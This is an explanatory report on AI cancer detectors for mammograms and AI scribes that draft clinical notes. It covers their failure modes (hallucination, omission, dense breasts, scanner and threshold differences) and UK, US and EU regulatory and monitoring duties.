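# AI for detecting cancer on medical images and writing clinical notes: how the tools fail, when they should hand over to a human, and how to monitor them

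## What the two kinds of tool do

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for cancer on medical images and to write clinical notes. The imaging tools work mostly on mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes take of women without symptoms. Most AI cancer detection relies on a specialised detector, an image model trained for one task that outputs a score or a marked region. The note-writing tools are ambient scribes, which UK bodies call ambient voice technology (AVT). They record a consultation between a clinician and a patient and use a large language model to draft the note for the patient's record. A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in free text. It can draft a radiology report, but it works very differently from a detector.

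### One mammogram through a detector

A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast. To build a detector, developers take a large archive of past mammograms with known outcomes and adjust a neural network until its output separates the women who had cancer from those who did not. For each new mammogram, the network computes a score for each suspicious region and often one for the whole examination. The software then compares each score with a threshold, above which it flags a case or routes it differently, and draws a mark on any region whose score is above the threshold.

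*Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* (2026), from the American educational charity DenseBreast-info, describes a 44-year-old woman with extremely dense breasts, meaning they contained a lot of tissue that, like tumours, shows up white on an X-ray. Transpara, a commercial detector, marked a subtle mass in her right breast and scored it 86, which counts as "elevated" (75 to 100). It also marked a second area and scored it 51, which counts as "intermediate" (49 to 74). Transpara doesn't mark areas with lower scores. The woman turned out to have invasive cancer at more than one site. The manufacturer supplied the case, so it shows the product at its best.

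A raw score only ranks findings, so a score of 86 does not mean an 86% chance of cancer. To turn a score into a probability, somebody has to count how many findings with that score proved to be cancer. According to DenseBreast-info, about 6% of the findings that Transpara marks as elevated are malignant, as are about 1 in 200 of the intermediate ones. Among women whose mammograms carry no mark, about 1 in 4,000 has cancer, though this figure needs further validation. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives a hundred findings a 6% chance of cancer, about six are cancers. A count from one population may not hold in another where cancer is more or less common.

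The radiologist then looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. In the United States a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Many European programmes have required two radiologists to read every mammogram, and AI has begun to replace the second radiologist there. Clinics also use the scores to sort the reading queue so that radiologists read the most suspicious mammograms first.

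### Why most flags are false

Two numbers describe how well a detector separates cases at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that it flags. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it does not flag. Take 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. (These are round figures for the arithmetic, not the performance of any product.)

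| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| All | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 54 of the 1,048 flags are right, about one in nineteen. This is because cancer is rare, not because the detector is poor. There are about 166 women without cancer for every woman with it, so flagging 10% of the healthy women produces far more flags than detecting 90% of the cancers. Raising specificity to 95% would halve the false flags, but nine flags in ten would still be wrong.

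Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but leaves more cancers unflagged. Diana Miglioretti of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American research network, described data from the Sacramento area in which half of the cancers found at screening were on the top-scoring 2% of mammograms (Miglioretti (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up*). Applied to the women in the table, a threshold that strict would flag 200 women, of whom 30 (15%) would have cancer, and miss the other 30 women with cancer. This estimate favours the detector, because the Sacramento figure leaves out cancers that screening missed. A clinic could sensibly use such a threshold to bring some women forward for follow-up, but not to clear everyone else.

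The radiologist can also dismiss a false flag before it becomes a false alarm for the patient. In the studies that DenseBreast-info reviews, AI helped radiologists find 1.0 to 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, equivalent to 10 to 14 more among the 10,000 women in the table, generally without increasing the number of false-positive examinations.

The bottom left cell of the table is the hardest to fill in with real data. A woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, so nobody knows at the time whether she is one of the 6 with cancer or the 8,946 without it. Some of these women return with an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. When researchers went back to mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, AI picked out between 27%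 and 58% of the cancers that later caused symptoms. That range is an upper limit on the benefit, because a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, and retrospective studies do not test whether radiologists would.

### The same image in a vision-language model

Suppose someone gives the 44-year-old's mammogram to a vision-language model and asks for a report. The model converts the image into numbers, places them alongside the words of the request, and generates an answer one word fragment at a time. The answer may read like a radiologist's report, with breast density, a description of any mass and a recommendation. The model can also answer follow-up questions, which a detector cannot do.

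The model has no score with a tested meaning. There is no threshold to raise or lower, and nobody can fill in the table until they have decided which sentences count as a flag. If a user asks how likely cancer is, the model will give a percentage, but it generates that percentage in the same way as the rest of the text. The percentage means something only after someone has checked many such answers against biopsies and later diagnoses.

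Free text, whether in an image report or an ambient scribe's note, can also contain two kinds of error that a score cannot. A hallucination is content that the image or conversation does not support, such as a mass that is not there. An omission is a fact that the text leaves out even though the image or conversation establishes it. Text with either error can still read fluently.

### One consultation through an ambient scribe

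Imagine a woman sees her general practitioner (GP) about a lump in her breast, with her husband in the room. She has not noticed any discharge. She wonders whether the lump is just an infection, and mentions that her sister had breast cancer at 44.

A phone or a dedicated microphone records the consultation. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the software may then reduce background noise, boost weak signals and cut long silences. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. Some accents, dialects and speech impairments make this step less accurate, and losing a single word can reverse the meaning. Clinicians have reported scribes that confused "did" with "did not". Some products also label who said what. If a label is wrong, the scribe may record a husband's remark about his own chest pain as his wife's symptom.

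A language model then condenses the transcript into a draft note, often following a template the clinician has chosen. It may copy phrases from the transcript or combine them into new sentences, which are easier to read but harder to trace back to what anyone said. NHS England gives the example of a patient's hypothetical statement being recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. In this consultation, the equivalent hallucination would be a note recording a breast infection. Leaving out the sister's cancer would be an omission, and the note would contain no odd sentence to alert the GP.

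The GP is then supposed to read the draft, correct it and approve it before anything else happens. The approved text goes into the patient's record through a direct connection or by copy and paste, and copying and pasting adds a risk of putting the note in the wrong place. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that only 55% of the current users surveyed had a scribe integrated into their computer system. The software can also use the same material to draft a referral to the breast clinic and a letter to the patient, and to attach clinical codes, the standard labels that let other systems search a record. A mistake the GP misses can therefore end up in several documents.

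Some products also suggest tasks or treatments. In the UK, a scribe intended to support diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*). The clinician is still in charge of the note. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) places current practice in the second of three stages that Enrico Coiera and colleagues proposed earlier. In the first stage, people write notes with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, AI drafts the notes and people finish them. Eventually, in the third, the computer documents by itself and prompts people for input only in exceptional cases.

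### Who uses them now

Some American breast-imaging clinics routinely use specialised cancer detectors. In a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, 47% had implemented a cancer-detection tool and another 11% planned to, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. The respondents were specialists who chose to answer, so the share across all American clinics could well be lower. Only 35% of users reported fewer recalls, although 59% of non-users expected a reduction. RadNet, which runs imaging centres, has studied its own AI workflow on more than 579,000 women at 109 community sites, according to a company announcement reported by Imaging Technology News (2025).

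Sweden has tested AI-supported reading in a randomised trial called MASAI. England is still testing AI for breast screening. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the EDITH study had begun recruiting and would invite nearly 700,000 women. The study will run for three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Ireland's health service was still only "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

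Scribes have spread faster, though the figures depend on what is counted. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that in June 2025, 1,744 of 2,784 American hospitals using Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, had adopted an ambient scribe (62.6%). The count includes every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so it is a poor guide to how many doctors use one. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

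British estimates differ more sharply. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe in September and October 2025, in 60% of their consultations on average. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs, put current use at 14% in August 2025. A month or two of growth cannot explain that gap. Neither sample was random. Derksen and colleagues recruited theirs through a market research company and got too many young and male doctors, although reweighting for sex and role raised the estimate only to 43%. A larger Nuffield Trust survey, which they cite, found 28% of respondents using AI tools of any kind, so 40% for scribes alone looks high for the GP workforce as a whole in 2025.

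*Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) reports that in the rest of the NHS, scribes are in use or on trial in outpatient clinics, emergency departments and community services. Coverage is patchy, and the products differ a good deal in what they do.

Vision-language models are at an earlier stage with mammograms. The evidence on them comes from benchmarks, which are stored sets of images with known answers, not from screening programmes. In the American Medical Association's survey, 17% of physicians said they used AI for "assistive diagnosis". That category does not distinguish detectors from chatbots, so the figure does not show how many doctors ask a general-purpose model about an image.

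### Busy readers and late answers

Detectors and scribes both give busy clinicians output that is usually good enough to accept. In the table, a radiologist who trusted every unflagged mammogram would be wrong about once in 1,500 cases. Small mistakes in scribe notes are more frequent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of users saw errors often or always. Most were minor, but 14% of users reported errors with significant or critical implications. Still, few notes contain an error that could hurt a patient, and a long run of acceptable drafts encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should lead one to question it.

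These errors may be discovered late or never. A missed cancer may be diagnosed as an interval cancer a year or more after the mammogram. An omission from a note may never be noticed, because the next doctor reads the note without having heard the conversation. Leung repeats a warning that nobody systematically collects data on how far scribes contribute to clinical errors or harm to patients. The national NHS evaluation due to publish in February 2027 will not fill this gap, because Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) exclude the clinical accuracy of the notes from its scope in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*. NHS England suggests asking suppliers how long they keep the audio and the transcript. Once both are gone, nobody can check a note against what the patient said.

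## Setting the intended use and finding the rules that apply

Someone has to write down what a detector or a scribe is for before anyone can judge whether it is failing. The written purpose also determines many of the legal rules that apply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by looking at its intended use.

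The manufacturer sets the intended use. The British regulations, reproduced in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), define it by what the manufacturer writes in the labelling, instructions and promotional material, so a line on a website counts. A hospital should then write a narrower statement for its own patients, machines and staff. It can leave out groups that the manufacturer allows, but if it adds groups, the manufacturer's evidence may not cover them.

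### Two statements that somebody can test

"Supports clinicians in the early detection of breast cancer" is a poor statement because no result could ever contradict it. A useful one is precise enough for someone to count the cases that break it. This one is for an invented detector in an English screening service:

> Detector D, version 4.2, marks suspicious regions on standard four-view digital mammograms of women aged 50 to 70 who attend routine screening and have no breast symptoms. Two qualified readers read every mammogram. The first decides before seeing any marks. The second sees the marks and records a reason for dismissing any region that scores above the threshold. The software never returns a woman to routine screening by itself. The service does not use it for women with breast implants or previous breast cancer surgery, for three-dimensional images, for incomplete sets of views,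 or for images from X-ray machines other than models A and B. Two readers assess those cases without the software.

A service manager could use last month's records to count the mammograms with implants that went through the software (there should be none) and the dismissed marks with no recorded reason. The intended-use statement mentions symptoms because cancer is more common in a clinic for women with lumps, so that clinic would need its own figures. It includes the version number because an update can change the scores. The service also needs a performance target, such as a minimum sensitivity, and has to measure performance on women who fit the statement.

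For an invented scribe in general practice:

> Scribe S, version 2.0, drafts a note from the audio of a face-to-face appointment, in English, between one GP and one adult patient, with or without one companion. The draft contains only what somebody said in the room, and includes every symptom, medicine, allergy, relevant family illness and agreed next step discussed. The GP reads the whole draft, corrects it and approves it before the software saves anything to the record or sends any letter. The practice does not use Scribe S for telephone calls, consultations through an interpreter or anyone who declines recording. The practice will not use Scribe S for patients with a speech impairment until it has tested the software with them.

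In the consultation about the breast lump, a note recording an infection would violate the second sentence, while a note omitting the sister's cancer would violate only the third. Many descriptions of scribes stop at the equivalent of the second sentence, so a nearly empty note would satisfy them. The human step can also be tested if the software logs when the GP opened and approved each draft, since a full page approved three seconds after it was opened can't have been read in full.

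A scribe is harder to keep within its intended use than a detector because it uses a language model. NHS England warns that users can accidentally take a scribe beyond its purpose through free-text instructions, for example by getting it to suggest a diagnosis. It expects suppliers to build in safeguards against this. A hospital can test these safeguards before buying a scribe by typing in requests outside its intended use and checking its responses.

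### Which scribes are medical devices

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its guidance on scribes, with nine examples.

| Example | What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for the clinician to check before saving | No |
| 3 | Sorts the information into problem lists, medication lists or forms for the clinician to confirm | No |
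| 4 | Suggests clinical codes that match terms somebody used | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, which may draw on the patient's record | No |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as example 2, but the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, then decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |
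| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation or conversation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output and the product adds no clinical judgement. The software in example 4 may offer the code for a breast lump if the GP says "breast lump". But if it inferred an abscess from talk of redness and fever, and offered that code, it would be deducing a diagnosis and would no longer fit the example.

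Examples 2 and 7 are the same software, but the advertising in example 7 makes it a device. The MHRA disregards a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if the manufacturer claims or implies a medical use elsewhere. In example 6, the manufacturer states that its product offers no clinical suggestions, and the screen carries a warning about the insights feature, but the manufacturer also promotes that feature to buyers.

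Example 8 combines filing the transcript unread with ordering tests, so it leaves unclear whether unread filing alone would make a scribe a device. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, says the example implies that it would but doesn't confirm it. Bristows thinks it probably would, since software that files notes without a human check is hard to describe as mere administrative help. A hospital that wants to switch off the approval step should first get the supplier's answer on this in writing.

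The MHRA says that unintended outputs and misuse by users do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, so hallucinations do not automatically change a product's status. It expects manufacturers to reduce these risks through design before relying on warnings. Bristows notes that the agency has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, so it is unclear what happens to a supplier that ignores this expectation. The MHRA might treat software with loosely defined limits as carrying an implied medical claim, or the supplier might fail the NHS's own safety standard and lose the right to sell to NHS organisations.

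### What changed from 2025, and who objects

The new guidance reversed NHS England's 2025 position. In June 2025 NHS England told the service that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I device status, according to SSLMCs, a group of the local committees that represent GPs. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, interpreted the 2025 guidance as covering any output beyond a verbatim transcript, once clinicians used it for a medical purpose. That interpretation relied on earlier MHRA guidance about digital mental health products, which Bristows calls ambiguous. The MHRA amended the earlier guidance on the same day in July, and NHS England removed its own account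 of the device rules.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that a summary is never just transcription, because the software has to judge what is important enough to include. If the summary informs a diagnosis, the RCP argues, the software is supporting a decision "in all but name". It also objects that similar products can fall under different rules because their makers market them differently, and that individual clinicians and hospitals will now bear more of the blame for a bad note. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ's *AI scribes* add that the policy relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. They also worry about lossy compression, in which software discards sound it treats as inessential before transcribing the rest. A clinician who checks the note against the transcript cannot detect a word lost at that stage.

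The MHRA's stated reason is clarity. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had all been asking which tools count as medical devices, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). The trade association techUK argues in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that most scribes are administrative tools and that Class I status was always a cautious interim measure. It says that rules should not set the same requirements for a scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm. It also notes that hospitals can still require device status when they buy.

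The industry's point about identical requirements is weak, because the 2025 position never imposed them. A scribe needed Class I registration, which its maker could declare without outside inspection, while a cancer detector needs a certificate from an independent body. The change therefore removed less scrutiny before sale than the critics' alarm suggests. The greater loss is after sale, because device manufacturers must by law monitor their products in use and report serious incidents, and makers of summarising scribes no longer have that duty. The RCP is also right about selection, because the MHRA's line depends on what a product adds to the conversation, so a scribe that regularly leaves out family history still counts as administrative.

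### Duties in Great Britain now

A mammography detector is clearly a medical device, since its purpose is to find disease. Under the classification rules that the MHRA applies, software allows "direct diagnosis" if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks. Such software is in at least Class IIa, so an approved body has to certify it. A scribe that estimated a patient's probability of disease, for clinicians to rely on when choosing treatment, would belong in the same class.

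A detector's manufacturer must produce documented evidence that the detector meets the essential safety requirements for its intended use, according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. After sale, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system, investigate and correct problems, and send the MHRA trend reports, periodic summaries and reports of serious incidents. New surveillance regulations took effect in June 2025, and MHRA (2025) presents them as a foundation for its wider reforms. The same rules apply to the scribes in examples 6 to 9.

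Hospitals in England have duties for every digital product, whether or not it is a medical device. NHS England tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer and to complete the documents that the DCB0160 standard requires: a hazard log, a monitoring plan and a safety case, which is the argument that the product is safe enough to use in that hospital. The supplier must meet a companion standard, DCB0129. The hospital should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare the supplier's reported figures with its own. For a scribe, that includes regular audits of the notes. For imaging, the Royal College of Radiologists has also issued guidance on monitoring. All of this applies to pilots too, which NHS England limits to four months.

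NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, which 19 companies had joined by July, according to HTN. A listing is weak evidence that a product is accurate, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that they have completed the submission.

In their joint letter to hospital leaders on 29 July, NHS England and the MHRA added two expectations. Boards should have a process for reviewing any change in function that might alter a product's regulatory status, because a supplier can turn example 2 into example 6 with one update. Contracts should give the hospital the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier replaces the underlying AI model. Without those rights, a hospital may not have access to the data it needs to meet its duty to monitor.

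These duties don't all have the same legal force. The device and surveillance regulations are law. The July guidance is the MHRA's reading of that law, and the agency says its guidance does not generally create enforceable duties. The letter to boards sets expectations, but a hospital that ignored them would still be in a weak legal position after an accident, because NHS England warns that liability can default to the hospital when no other party clearly bears it.

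General-purpose vision-language models fit badly into this scheme. Under the MHRA's reasoning about misuse, a chatbot sold without medical claims does not become a medical device just because a radiologist uploads a mammogram to it. No manufacturer then monitors how the model performs on mammograms. The hospital would have to produce all the evidence itself, which is a good reason to forbid this use outside research.

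### Duties in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition of a device. Scribes that draft notes usually reach clinics as this kind of software, without FDA review. The Act also exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. That exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a cancer detector is still a device.

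The detector's manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals and outpatient imaging centres must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices don't have to report either. None of these rules requires a clinic to track a detector's sensitivity, but federal mammography rules require every facility to follow up its positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results. That audit covers the radiologists' readings, but a clinic that also stored the detector's scores could check the software against the same outcomes.

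Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device whose software may change after approval. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. For example, a company that wants its detector to handle images from a new X-ray machine might commit in its plan to retraining the network, testing the new version on a fixed set of mammograms with known outcomes, and releasing it only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated limits. If the company follows the plan, it can release the update without a new application. Extending the detector to women with symptoms would change the intended use and fall outside the plan. A hospital should ask for the plan's contents, because they show which changes may arrive without another FDA review.

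In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in Class IIa or higher. An independent body must therefore assess a cancer detector before it is sold, and the manufacturer must then run a surveillance system, write regular safety reports and report serious incidents. The same regulation applies in Northern Ireland, which the MHRA's July guidance does not cover. Bristows reports that the EU has no definitive guidance on AI scribes, although the Norwegian regulator has reportedly referred a case to the committee that handles borderline products.

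The EU AI Act will add to these duties. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment, as cancer detectors do. The manufacturer will have to run a monitoring system. The hospital will have to assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it according to the instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the manufacturer about risks. The text adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Hospitals should therefore plan from the Act as amended. Under either date, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to a detector in December 2026.

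### What the UK has promised

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main criticism was that existing rules suit products that stay the same after approval. It recommended monitoring AI devices continuously for as long as they are in use, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a hospital would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits until evidence showed it was safe enough for fuller approval.

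The Commission also found that many AI products reach the market as self-declared Class I devices, with little known about their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants more oversight of some of these products before use, a clearer definition of a medical device, contracts that divide the risk controls between manufacturer and hospital, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. In the argument about scribes, the Commission therefore shared the critics' worry about weak oversight, but it had little confidence in the Class I registration they were sorry to lose.

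On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. This has not changed the law, and some commitments in MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) are firmer than others. The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026, and to consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and how they are classified. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The government promised only to explore staged authorisation, a good deal less than the Commission asked for. The MHRA is also opening a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products, which will concentrate on monitoring after sale. An earlier Airlock workshop examined US-style change control plans, but MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* states that the findings are not agency policy.

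A hospital buying a scribe now should allow for the 2027 consultation, because software classed as administrative when a three-year contract is signed could be reclassified as a medical device before the contract ends. The contract should specify who pays for certification and what happens if the supplier fails to get it.

The table gives the monitoring duties as they stand in December 2026. The hospital duties listed for Great Britain are those in England.

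| Product | Where | Manufacturer or supplier | Hospital or clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised cancer detector | Great Britain | Runs surveillance; sends the MHRA trend, summary and serious-incident reports | Keeps a safety case and hazard log; monitors performance with its own data |
| | United States | Investigates complaints; reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Reports deaths and serious injuries (doctors' offices exempt); audits mammography outcomes |
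| | European Union | Runs surveillance; writes safety reports; reports serious incidents | Follows national rules; AI Act duties to monitor and keep logs come later |
| Scribe that transcribes or summarises for review | Great Britain | No device duties; must meet the NHS supplier safety standard in England | Same safety documents as for a detector; audits notes for errors |
| | United States | Usually no FDA duties | No FDA duty to monitor |
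| | European Union | Unsettled | Follows national rules |
| Scribe that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without review | Great Britain | Same as for a detector | Same as for a detector, plus audits of notes |
| | United States | Same as for a detector, unless the decision-support exemption applies | Reports deaths and serious injuries if the product is a device |
| | European Union | Same as for a detector if the product is a device | Follows national rules; AI Act duties come later if the product is high-risk |
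| General vision-language model sold without medical claims | Great Britain | No device duties | Same safety documents as for a detector, with no manufacturer surveillance to draw on |

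## How specialised cancer detectors fail

A detector can miss cancers or raise false alarms for two reasons. Its network may score a cancer lower than many healthy breasts, or it may rank the images sensibly but use a threshold that is too high or too low. Changing the threshold cannot fix a bad ranking, so anyone investigating a run of errors has to check whether the ranking is at fault.

Researchers measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of cancer-free women flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC doesn't depend on which threshold the clinic uses, a detector can keep a high AUC in a clinic where its threshold flags far too many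 women or far too few.

### Cancers hidden by dense tissue

Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so a tumour in a dense breast may have no visible edge for a radiologist or a network to detect.

Marthe Larsen of the Cancer Registry of Norway and her colleagues measured the effect of breast density in a study published in August 2026. They ran version 2.1 of Transpara on 200,000 past screening examinations from eight Norwegian centres, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. The examinations included 1,235 cancers found at screening and 368 interval cancers. The AUC, which measures ranking rather than the detection rate, fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest. The detector ranked a healthy woman above a woman with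 cancer in 4.5% of pairs in the least dense group and 14.3% in the densest, about three times as often.

Interval cancers account for most of the fall. Their rate rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest. When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, the AUC did not differ significantly between density groups. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* adds that 93.3% of the screen-detected cancers in the densest group received the top score of 10, against 86.7% in the least dense. Counting only screen-detected cancers is an easy test, because it leaves out the cancers that dense tissue hid from the radiologists.

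Between 33% and 41% of the interval cancers also had the top score, depending on breast density. DenseBreast-info concludes that current AI could reduce interval cancers by at least that much. This is too generous, because a radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a mammogram with a top score will often dismiss the score, and will usually be right. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues' *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024), an earlier Norwegian study with the same ten-point scale, found that 10.5% of all examinations scored 10 and that fewer than 7% of those involved cancer.

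At screening, a dense breast with a hidden cancer can look the same as a healthy one and get the same low score. The failure becomes visible later, as interval cancers accumulate among women with dense breasts and low scores.

The software's density labels are inconsistent, which makes them an unreliable way to choose women with the densest breasts for another test. In the Norwegian study, the software put a woman's left and right breasts in different density groups in 18.5% of examinations. It placed 6.7% of Hologic examinations in the densest group, compared with 3.3% of Siemens examinations, although differences between the women may explain part of that gap.

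### Rare tumour types

A tumour type that appears in few training images has little influence on what the network learns. If it also looks unlike the common types, the network may give it a low score.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. About 13% of the cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. Two of the systems performed differently on in situ and invasive cancers. The third did not, and the researchers suggest that its developers may have handled the imbalance in their training data better.

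In situ cancers are still common enough to study, but cases of rarer types quickly become too few. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's detector in the NHS in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. Screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women in their data. At that rate, a type that makes up 1% of cancers would reach 150 cases only after nearly two million mammograms. A single hospital therefore can't detect this failure from its own statistics, but it can record the tumour type of every missed cancer, notice when several share one, and pool its records with other services.

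### Unfamiliar scanners and image processing

Mammography machines adjust contrast and sharpen edges before anyone sees the image, and manufacturers do this differently. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) warn in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that a detector trained on images processed in particular ways may work less well on images from other machines or with other settings.

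*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three machines. For all the mammograms combined, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 23 out of 100.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score of screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
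| Mammograms flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for that machine alone | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of two radiologists without AI | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

The detector's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference beforehand. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine recovered some of the missed cancers but left sensitivity well below that of the radiologists, so the detector was also poor at ranking the Philips mammograms. The Philips figures come from only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose and tested each threshold on the same mammograms, which inflates the results. They suspect that the developer trained the network on too few Philips images, though differences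 in processing could also explain the low scores.

Radiologists who have learned from Siemens images that cancers usually score around 75 may also dismiss a cancer that scores 28 on a Philips image.

In Sweden, all three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested ranked Philips images more accurately than GE ones. A threshold set on GE images was too low for Philips images and raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%. A threshold set on Philips images and applied to GE ones reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. In the Swiss programme, the common threshold was instead too high for Philips images. These errors therefore can't be attributed to the Philips machine itself, and hospitals need to test each combination of detector and machine.

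A hospital can spot this failure within weeks, without waiting for any diagnosis, by plotting the median score and the share of flagged mammograms separately for each machine.

### Why a threshold does not travel

A threshold can produce more false alarms at a new site even when the detector finds the same share of cancers there. Suppose two sites each screen 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and both use a threshold of 50. At each site, 90% of the cancers score above 50. Among healthy women, 6% score above 50 at site A, but 12% do at site B because its newer machine shows more harmless specks of calcium.

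| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Healthy women flagged | 596 of 9,940 | 1,193 of 9,940 |
| All flags | 650 | 1,247 |
| Share of flags that are cancer | 1 in 12 | 1 in 23 |

Sensitivity is the same, but site B has nearly twice as many flags to review. It could raise its threshold to reduce the flags, but it would probably then miss some of the 54 cancers.

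Kelly and colleagues set thresholds with mammograms from around 2016, then ran Google's detector at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect care. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, as it had been on the old images. Yet the detector would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the detector's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. New equipment was one likely cause of the high recall rates, since in the older data the detector had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

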